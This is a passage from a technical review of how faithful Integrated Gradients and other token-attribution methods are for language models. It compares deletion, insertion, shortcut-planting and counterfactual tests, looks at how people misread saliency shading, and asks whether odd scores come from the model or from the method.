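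Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, included IG in deletion and insertion tests. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on two sets of movie reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. They changed 5% of the tokens at a time and tracked how often the answer differed from the original. The numbers below are areas under the curve of that rate. Higher is better for deletion, and lower for insertion.

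| Model and dataset | Deletion: IG, random | Insertion: IG, random |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, IMDB | 0.169, 0.177 | 0.128, 0.172 |
| Llama, SST2 | 0.282, 0.287 | 0.217, 0.258 |
| Llama, BoolQ | 0.285, 0.229 | 0.114, 0.209 |
| Mistral, IMDB | 0.173, 0.189 | 0.119, 0.185 |
| Mistral, SST2 | 0.301, 0.290 | 0.207, 0.265 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 0.281, 0.234 | 0.131, 0.223 |

IG clearly beat random scores on insertion in all six cases, but on deletion only for BoolQ. Among the nine rankings compared, including a random one, IG came seventh on average deletion for both models. On insertion, it came sixth for one model and fifth for the other.

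Redundant evidence can produce this pattern. For example, a ten-word review might contain three words of praise, any one of which is enough for a positive prediction. If a method ranks two of them first and second but the third last, insertion restores the prediction after one word, compared with an average of 2.75 words for a random order. Deletion changes the prediction only when the tenth word is removed, compared with an average of 8.25 words for a random order. A helpful word could be ranked last because its score has the wrong sign or is merely too small, so weak deletion results are not evidence of sign reversals.

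Huang and Chan's main tests also use the size of the scores. An older "soft" test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, which has to lie between 0 and 1. Huang and Chan noticed that this compares methods unfairly, because an input with more words left stays closer to the original. On IMDB, the test kept about 18 words on average with IG scores and 80 with random ones. They therefore raise all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04 keep 0.84 words on average, while their square roots, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, keep 1.4.

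They ran this version on five datasets, two of which required free text instead of a label. Higher is better in both columns.

| Model | Keeping: IG, random | Removing: IG, random |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.504, 0.427 | 0.864, 0.779 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.458, 0.365 | 0.499, 0.499 |
| Llama 70B | 0.601, 0.510 | 0.366, 0.377 |

For the largest model, IG ranked third of eight methods at keeping and last at removing. Grad-ELLM, the researchers' own method, had the best average at removing for all three models, but they chose how many layers it uses using results on the same measure. Because scores must lie between 0 and 1, this test can't represent a word that counts against the prediction.

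A method can also do well on a removal test by finding a few decisive words. On HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that masking IG's top tokens greatly reduced accuracy, but that these tokens were often a narrow set of explicitly toxic keywords. The paper argues that IG overlooks words whose importance depends on context. Masking only the top tokens can't show how much the model relied on those other words.

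### Planting a shortcut

Deletion tests have no independent record of which words the model used. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, created one by teaching models a rule of their own design:

1. They added special tokens to copies of some training texts and set the labels according to those tokens.
2. They trained one model on the mixed data and another on the original data only.
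3. They checked that the first model got nearly 100% of new texts with the tokens right, while the second stayed at 50%.
4. They ranked the tokens in these texts by score and counted how many of the top ones were shortcut tokens.

In the simplest shortcut, a single token determined the label. In the second, that token determined the label only when another special token was present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. The last two are pure interactions, like "very" with "good".

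The table shows their precision (the share of top-ranked tokens that were shortcut tokens), averaged over three datasets and all three shortcuts. LIME removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the results. The LSTM, a recurrent network, has no mask token, so the researchers used its unknown-word token instead.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 removals | 0.83 | 0.85 |
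| IG, mask baseline, logit | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| IG, mask baseline, probability | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| IG, zero baseline, logit | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| IG, padding baseline, logit | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |

IG with a zero baseline was the best method in this table for the LSTM and one of the worst for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, which would help the gradient norm, but they didn't test this. All of these results are far above chance, since a random ranking of a 20-token sentence would put a single shortcut token first 5% of the time.

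On BERT, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input, to two decimals, in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, whether the target was a logit or a probability. Bastings and colleagues conclude that taking more steps from a zero baseline makes no difference. But the code may instead have taken every gradient at the real input. The two methods would then be identical, and switching from logits to probabilities would multiply all the scores in a text by the same factor, leaving their order unchanged. The published numbers are consistent with both explanations.

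This test depends partly on sign. Bastings and colleagues ranked signed scores from most positive to most negative, so a shortcut token with a negative score counted as a miss. The ranking therefore tests the sign of only the one or two planted tokens in each text. The gradient norm, the most successful method on BERT, gives scores without signs.

### Replacing the top tokens with natural text

Removing tokens often leaves text that no one would write, and a model's output on such text may have little to do with the missing words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tried to avoid this by using a second language model as an editor. They masked the top 10% of tokens by attribution score and had the editor fill the gaps so that the classifier would switch to its second most likely label. If the label didn't change,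 they masked another 10%, up to a limit of 50%. The editor should need to replace fewer tokens when the scores are more faithful.

The classifier was Gemma-2b, tested both fine-tuned for each task and in a general instruction-tuned version. The table gives the average percentage of tokens masked over 200 texts per dataset and three editors, and lower is better. AG News contains news stories sorted by topic. Erasure is leave-one-out with the token's embedding set to zero, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from random removals.

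| Method | Fine-tuned: SST-2, IMDB, AG News | Instruction-tuned: SST-2, IMDB, AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5, 30.6, 44.0 | 41.2, 42.8, 44.5 |
| Erasure | 35.2, 33.3, 42.6 | 41.1, 43.2, 43.3 |
| Gradient times input | 41.0, 36.3, 43.3 | 43.2, 41.6, 43.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0, 43.8, 44.9 | 43.7, 43.5, 42.9 |
| IG | 45.1, 43.4, 44.8 | 44.7, 43.5, 43.2 |
| Random | 45.0, 43.2, 44.7 | 44.6, 45.8, 43.1 |

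IG performed as well as random scores in five of the six columns and slightly better in the other. This is the most negative result for IG among these studies, but two details of the set-up may have contributed to it.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a zero baseline and only five steps. In the earlier RMSNorm example, five even steps would recover about 0.3% of the total change. But Nguyen and colleagues found influential tokens with five steps, so few steps don't always ruin the scores.

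The second detail is how they computed the contrast between the two labels. For gradients and erasure, they explained the difference between the two outputs. For IG and KernelSHAP, they scored each label separately, divided each set of scores by its overall magnitude and then subtracted. If two words score 4 and 3 for the predicted label and 0 and 1 for the other, the proper contrast is 4 and 2. After scaling, the scores are 0.8 and 0.6 for the first label and 0 and 1 for the second, so the contrast becomes 0.8 and −0.4, and the second word appears to count against the prediction. The scaling does no harm if the two outputs are probabilities that always add up to 1, because one set of scores is then the exact negative of the other. Still, IG and KernelSHAP were the only two methods that did no better than random on the fine-tuned model.

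The test uses only the order of the scores. A changed label is also weak evidence about the original words, because the editor supplies the new words and can put "terrible" in a gap where the original word had no influence.

### How unnatural the altered texts were

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how odd the altered texts were by the probability each classifier assigned to them. They called a text unnatural if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. For the instruction-tuned model, 20% to 81% of texts were unnatural after deletion, depending on the attribution method, and more than 93% were unnatural after replacement with mask or unknown-word tokens. With the editors, 1% to 11% were unnatural.

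For the fine-tuned model, the rate was never above 2.3%, even for texts full of mask tokens. Since such texts aren't natural, the low rate shows that fine-tuning had made the model much less sensitive to strange text, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also conclude. On this model, all the ways of removing tokens ranked the attribution methods similarly. On the instruction-tuned model, the three editors still gave similar rankings, but the other removal methods often didn't.

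### Comparing with random tokens under two kinds of removal

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, made the choice of removal method their main subject. They keep the top 20% of tokens and measure how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{s(\text{kept tokens})-s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input})-s(\text{empty input})}$$

where *s* is the model's score for its original prediction. If a review scores 0.78, an empty input 0.50 and the kept words 0.72, retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. They then repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so chance is about 50%. Only membership of the top 20% counts. The sign and size of a score have no further effect.

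They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using attention weights and a method they call only "gradient" and do not define. They left out IG for these models because of its memory requirements, so the language-model results are at best indirect evidence about IG.

One version of the test deleted the other 80% of the tokens. Another filled the gaps with stretches of text from other examples, after filtering out words that give away the label. The difference was largest for attention scores in Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with filled gaps. The win rate for gradient scores on the same model and task hardly changed, at 83.7% with deletion and 83.4% with filled gaps.

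On IMDB, the longest texts in the study, filling the gaps gave higher win rates for attention in four of the seven models. For Llama 3.2, the rate rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. Basu and Chakraborty think that deleting most of a long review damages the input too badly. They cut all texts at 512 tokens, so these results provide little evidence about prompts with thousands of tokens. The needle-in-a-haystack test used such prompts but did not include IG.

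They also report that 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than chance when tested by deletion. Fourteen of these used the gradient method, which often highlighted function words at the start of a sentence. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", it highlighted "a" and did worse than every random set.

But many of the 18 are too close to chance to count as failures. Several have win rates between 47% and 50%, and only two are below 40%. Ties also count as losses, which lowers win rates on short texts. In a five-token text, the top 20% is a single token, and a randomly chosen token matches it a fifth of the time, so a random ranking would win only 40% of comparisons. This affects sentences of ordinary length much less.

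The wording of the prompt also mattered. With GPT-2 on e-SNLI, the gradient method's win rate was 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6% with three different prompts. The first two rates are clearly worse than chance, but GPT-2 answered only 31% to 34% of these questions correctly, which is what guessing among three answers would achieve.

Basu and Chakraborty argue that comparing with random sets cancels out the effects of unnatural text, because the same damage affects both sides. Another of their results suggests that the cancellation is incomplete. For GPT-2 on SST-2, attention scores won 59.8% of comparisons when words were deleted, but only 12.9% when they were replaced with unknown-word tokens. The two rates should have been much closer if the damage had canceled out.

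The paper reports IG results only for BERT, on five datasets. IG's sufficiency score, which measures how well the top tokens preserve the prediction, was second of four methods on SST-2, at 0.492 against 0.617 for LIME. On IMDB it was last, at 0.149 against 0.519 for the gradient method. IG was not significantly better than random on any example in any dataset, although the paper also describes IG's results on models like BERT as strong.

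The 0% score is weaker evidence against IG than it appears. With 100 random sets per review, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. After correcting for 500 tests, no review can count as significant unless IG beats all or nearly all of the random sets on at least 50 reviews, so it could have done well on 40 and still scored 0%.

### Finding the influential example in a prompt

Two studies of in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, reached opposite conclusions about IG. In the earlier one, by Ye and colleagues (Findings of ACL 2025), a method had to find the one example that settles an ambiguous rule. They tested six Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on 360 questions per task and kept only the questions the model answered correctly. Erasing each example in turn worked best overall. Among the gradient-based methods,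 the gradient norm was usually the best and IG was the worst, though IG was also the only one that did not explain the contrast with the rival answer.

The supposedly decisive example didn't always decide the answer. In one task, "aaba" becomes "b", which could mean "take the third letter" or "take the odd one out". When Ye and colleagues removed the decisive example, Gemma-2-2B still answered 98% of the questions correctly if the rule was about position, but only 0.5% if it was about the odd letter. The model evidently defaulted to the position rule, so there was little reason to expect a faithful method to pick the decisive example for the half of the questions that used that rule. If erasure picked at random among ten examples for those questions and always found the decisive one for the rest, it would be right 55% of the time, close to its actual accuracy of 56%. This problem lowers the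 highest accuracy to expect from any faithful method, but it doesn't explain why IG did worse than the other gradient methods.

Another reason, according to Ye and colleagues, is that the prompt's embeddings may no longer represent the same task halfway along the path, so the gradients there may relate to a different task.

*Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, a 2025 workshop poster by Datta, Wang and colleagues, reports that IG reliably captures how much each example influences the prediction. It also reports that later examples generally score higher, in line with methods that don't use gradients. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't name the models, so its results are hard to compare with those of the other study, which covered six models and six tasks. The two studies' findings may be compatible, since IG could track the measured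 influence of examples reasonably well and still miss the example that a task's designers consider decisive.

Agreement with other methods makes it more likely that the preference for later examples comes from the model, but attribution methods often disagree about position. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) found that different methods had opposite position preferences, and concluded that such a preference can come from the model, the method or both. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats this caution and gives two possible reasons a method might create the preference: the choice of baseline and the unnatural inputs that removal creates. *Explanation Bias is a Product* reports results from a task about detecting causal statements. On inputs that contained such statements, IG had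 the strongest preference for particular sentence positions in both models tested. Moving the same example to different places in a prompt, and measuring both its score and the effect of removing it, would separate the model's preference from the method's.

### Which disagreements the data settle

Part of the disagreement is about what faithfulness means. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines it relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance for errors in predicting their effects. By this definition, the same scores can be faithful to masking and unfaithful to deletion without contradiction. A user who plans to delete words should test with deletion, even if filling the gaps produces more natural text.

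For BERT, switching the baseline from padding to mask tokens, with everything else unchanged, raised average precision on planted shortcuts from 0.36 to 0.65. The mask also did better in Enguehard's removal tests. Most decoder-only models have no mask token, so they need a different baseline. For Gemma-2-2B, Ye and colleagues got consistently better results with zero vectors than with padding.

The target output matters too, since explaining a probability instead of a logit lowered BERT's precision with the mask from 0.65 to 0.46. Increasing the steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference in most of the shortcut tests. It helped mainly when BERT had to combine two tokens and the target was a probability, raising precision on SST2 from 0.37 to 0.48. None of these studies compared five or 16 steps with 100 on the same language model, so the effect of using so few steps on the results for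 Gemma, Llama and Mistral is unknown.

The evidence also shows that the way tokens are removed can reverse a test's conclusion about faithfulness, at least for attention scores, but it doesn't establish which removal method is best. Deletion shortens the text, mask tokens may be unfamiliar to the model, and both editors and borrowed text introduce words that can themselves change the prediction.

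It is not yet known whether IG generally beats random scores on decoder-only models. Huang and Chan's insertion results show that it can, on two models and three datasets. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results on Gemma suggest otherwise, but their model, task, number of steps, contrast and test all differ from Huang and Chan's. Repeating the Gemma experiment with 100 steps and a proper contrast between the labels would show how much of the failure is due to IG.

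The gradient norm's lead over IG is more consistent. It did better on planted shortcuts in BERT, on natural replacements in the fine-tuned Gemma and on most of the in-context tasks. That is a reason to prefer it for finding influential tokens in these models, and it also takes less compute. But it can't replace IG for finding out whether a word raised or lowered the output.

A test of whether the signs are right would have to compare the sign of each token's score with the sign of its leave-one-out effect, and report large and small scores separately. The closest results come from Nguyen and colleagues, who removed the most positive and most negative tokens in groups, and Im and colleagues, who correlated scores with the effects of removing single vectors inside the model. The impossibility theorems rule out a guarantee that signs are right, but none of the benchmarks above measures how often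 they are wrong.

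## When the reader's intuition is the mistaken part

An odd score may accurately describe a model that handles language badly. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues used IG to look for such flaws in three question-answering systems, then built inputs that made the systems fail (*Did the Model Understand the Question?*, 2018). Two of the four researchers had helped develop IG.

### A model that ignored most of the question

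The first system answered questions about photographs. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", it correctly answered "very". Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", got high scores, though most readers would expect "symmetrical" to matter most.

Mudrakarta and colleagues then replaced low-scoring words. The system still answered "very" when they asked how spherical the bricks were, and even how fast the bricks were speaking. They needed this step because a score near zero doesn't prove that a model ignores a word. Let *h* be 1 when "how" is present and *s* be 1 when "symmetrical" is present. With a zero baseline, two different models give the same scores:

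| Output for the answer "very" | Score of "how" | Score of "symmetrical" | Output after removing "symmetrical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2*h* | 2 | 0 | 2, unchanged |
| *h* + 2*hs* − *s* | 2 | 0 | 1, down from 2 |

Only the first model ignores "symmetrical". The answers about spherical and speaking bricks suggest that the real system was more like the first.

To test this on more questions, the researchers ranked words by how often they got the highest score in a question, and deleted all but the top few from every question. With only the word "color" left, the system kept more than half of its original accuracy, but it kept 44.3% even with empty questions, by guessing from the picture. In another test, they replaced the subject of each question with a noun that consistently scored low, such as "childhood" or "tweet". Of the questions the system had answered correctly, 75.6% got the same answer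 as before, which shows that the system often ignored the subject. The test doesn't show how well IG predicted which nouns the system would ignore, because the researchers did not try high-scoring nouns for comparison.

### Turning an odd score into a prediction

The next test did include a comparison. If generic words such as "many" and "what" influence the system's answers, adding them in a phrase that doesn't change the question's meaning should produce wrong answers. Adding a similar phrase made of low-scoring words should cause fewer wrong answers. The researchers tried this on the photograph system and on Neural Programmer, which answers questions about tables. The results table counts a question as correct only if the system answered it correctly with every phrase in the group.

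| System | Original accuracy | With high-scoring phrases | With low-scoring phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 61.1% | 19% | 46.9% |
| Tables | 33.5% | 3.3% | 27.1% |

Some of the difference could come from the choice of phrases. For the tables, four high-scoring phrases were compared with two low-scoring ones, but two of the high-scoring phrases alone lowered accuracy to 5.6%. For the photographs, the high-scoring phrases tended to be longer, but accuracy was also lower with a high-scoring phrase when both phrases had four words. It was 32.5% with the high-scoring "in not many words" and 49.8% with the low-scoring "answer this for me". The high-scoring words evidently did influence these systems.

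Neural Programmer turns each question into a short program of operations on a table. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", one operation was "first", which picks the first row. The answer was right only because the table happened to be sorted by number of gold medals. For the choice of "first", IG gave "gold" 0.98 and "most" −0.62. The negative score for "most" may be correct, even though the question asks for a maximum. With an empty question, the system chose the operation "max" at this step, so "most" may have favored "max" over "first", though nobody tested this by removing the word.

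The choice of "first" suggests the system should do worse when the rows are reordered. On altered tables from an earlier study, its accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%. This confirms that it depended on row order, though not that "gold" was the trigger.

The third system answered questions about passages of text. Other researchers had already fooled such systems by adding a misleading sentence to the passage. Mudrakarta and colleagues predicted that this attack would fail more often when the added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question. In 1,000 cases, it failed 63% of the time when such a word was missing and 40% of the time otherwise. This is weaker evidence than the phrase tests because a sentence that lacks one of the question's nouns resembles the question less, so it might fail to fool the system whatever the noun's score. Sentences lacking only a low-scoring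 noun would have been a better comparison.

The researchers regard their attacks as empirical validation of the scores. The attacks support using IG to find influential words in these systems, but they don't test whether the scores have the right signs. Adding a phrase also creates a new input, whereas a score describes the original one.

### Newer models also respond to odd tokens

These systems are old, but newer language models also respond strongly to text that readers would call irrelevant. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. Across 30 characters, accuracy on the exam questions in MMLU varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 29.4 points for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 lost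 about as much accuracy as open-weight models when individual words in a prompt changed, but lost little when the prompt was padded with extra text.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) describe a close parallel to the spherical bricks. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. When they replaced key words with antonyms, as in "Where is Paris undefined?", the 13-billion-parameter model still gave the original answer 93% of the time, the same rate as with synonyms. With random words in the same grammatical pattern, as in "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", the rate was 13%. The training data encouraged this behavior, so the experiment shows that models can learn it but not how often they do in ordinary training.

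None of these three studies tested IG scores. They make it more plausible that a high score for a separator, or a low one for a content word, could be correct, but they can't confirm any particular score.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses IG to choose prompt edits. The researchers scored tokens by how much they led two Phi-3 models to treat a prompt as a test, then used the scores to build a dictionary for editing prompts. Because they set the gradients for their own instructions to zero, the scores could not show whether those instructions also influenced the models.

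### How people misread scores

A reader can also misunderstand an accurate score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews, in which darker red shading marked words as more important to a sentiment model. For each sentence, participants rated one word's importance to the model from 1 to 7. The shading was random, so it was unrelated to features such as word length.

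Shade had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, but other factors also affected them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. The same shade got a lower rating when other words in the sentence were darker. Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings, which suggests that participants partly rated what they themselves would have found important. One participant gave a red period only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter, which would be a mistake if the model did rely on the period.

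A German version with 25 participants and a fact-checking task confirmed the effect of word length but not that of rank within the sentence. For a third experiment, Schuff and colleagues recruited 60 new participants, collected 9,000 ratings and replaced the random shades with IG scores from a sentiment model. They also tried two other displays, one with shades adjusted to compensate for the errors predicted from the first experiment and one that showed the scores as bars. The table shows which features had a statistically significant effect on ratings beyond that of the score itself.

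| Feature | Ordinary shading | Adjusted shading | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the score in its sentence | yes | yes | yes |
| Word frequency | yes | yes | yes |
| When the sentence appeared in the experiment | no | no | yes |
| Sentence length | no | yes | no |
| Sentiment of the word | no | yes | no |

Bars removed the effect of word length, probably because a long word no longer had a larger colored area. Schuff and colleagues say the adjusted shading also removed the effect of when a sentence appeared. But that effect was not significant with ordinary shading in this experiment, and the adjusted shading introduced effects of sentence length and sentiment. The displays used only shades of red, so the study doesn't show how people read negative scores.

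The shading of neighboring words can also affect how important a word seems. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar study with 100 participants and sentences from Wikipedia. With random shading, a darker word on the left tended to raise the importance rating of a moderately shaded word if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York", and to lower it if they were unrelated. Neighbors also had an effect when the shading showed scores from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, but the pattern was different. After an edit, an unedited word might therefore seem to have changed in importance because the word next to it has a new color, even if its own score is the same.

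### When the preference belongs to the method

A preference for certain tokens or positions can come from the attribution method as well as the model. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok looked for such preferences using BERT and ModernBERT models trained on artificial 20-token texts with random labels. One dataset contained only periods and commas. Neither the kind of token nor its position could help predict a label, and the models performed at about chance.

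For each model, the researchers trained ten copies with different random seeds and recorded which token scored highest in each of 1,000 test texts. They measured how far these choices were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1. The table covers the dataset of periods and commas. The paper lists IG with and without multiplication by the input, and the multiplied version appears to be the standard one.

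| Method | Position: BERT, ModernBERT | Period or comma: BERT, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.53, 0.66 | 0.06, 0.01 |
| IG without multiplication | 0.11, 0.16 | 0.02, 0.10 |
| IG with multiplication | 0.31, 0.34 | 0.04, 0.11 |
| LIME | 0.23, 0.07 | 0.03, 0.03 |

A position distance of 0.31 would result if one of the 20 positions had the highest score in about 32% of texts, instead of 5%, and the others shared the rest equally. For periods and commas, a distance of 0.10 corresponds to a split of roughly 62% to 38%. So the highest scores were not evenly spread even when there was nothing to learn.

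The researchers conclude that the methods are probably responsible, mainly because different methods gave higher scores to different positions on the same model. This is suggestive, but methods that measure different quantities can disagree without either being wrong. Also, a model trained on random labels still computes some function of its input, and that function may actually depend more on some positions than on others.

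The removal tests are inconclusive. For every method, removing the top tokens barely changed the average probability of the correct label. But the labels were random, so removing a token with a large effect would raise that probability in some texts and lower it in others, and the changes would cancel out in the average.

The second experiment was the causal-statement task mentioned earlier, which the models learned almost perfectly. Each text had three real sentences and appeared in all six possible orders, so if the top score always followed the same sentence, it would fall equally often in the first, middle and last positions. In BERT, the top scores leaned towards the last sentence, and IG had the strongest position preference on texts with causal statements. In ModernBERT, a version of SHAP had the strongest preference on these texts, with a distance of 0.11, while LIME's was only 0.01.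 Both methods remove parts of the text, so methods of the same general kind can disagree about position.

Odd scores also appear when models seem to have read the text correctly. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* examines cases in which a model copied the right answer from its prompt but none of the five highest-scoring tokens matched that answer. In about a third of these cases on short prompts, the top scores fell on punctuation, function words or standard phrases such as "Fact:". Misreading is a less convincing explanation here, although those tokens may still have helped the model find the answer.

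### What would count against "the model is odd"

"The model is odd" can explain any score after the fact. If a period scores highly, perhaps the model relies on punctuation, and if "not" scores near zero, perhaps it ignores negation. The explanation becomes informative only when it predicts something that could turn out to be false. The phrase tests of 2018 suggest a procedure:

1. Write down which words should matter, and whether removing them should raise or lower the target output.
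2. Choose comparison words of similar length and type with scores near zero.
3. Make the same kind of edit to both groups, in texts that played no part in finding the pattern.
4. Compare the changes in the target output.

The second step matters because almost any edit can disturb a model, and the third because testing many words will turn up apparent effects by chance. If each of 20 irrelevant words has a 5% chance of seeming to matter, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Recording the target output for each text is also better than relying on average accuracy, because predictions that flip in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) raises this problem for prompts with irrelevant context added.

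If the positive score of "very" came from an oddity in the "not very good" model, removing the word should lower the output. The output rises instead, so the model is not odd in the way the score suggests. In the essay graders, by contrast, a false claim with a positive score did raise the grade in two of the three systems.

Redundant words might explain a failed prediction, but that explanation needs to be tested by removing those words together. Otherwise, anyone could defend any score by assuming that the text contains a redundant word somewhere.

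*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends another control, running the same analysis on a network with random weights. It reports that simple analyses of a BERT model with random weights appeared to find information about the sentiment of movie reviews. If periods score highest as often in the random network as in the trained one, their high scores are not evidence that training taught the model to rely on them. The scores could still be faithful to both networks, since a random network can also respond strongly to periods. This control therefore doesn't replace removing the periods and measuring the output.
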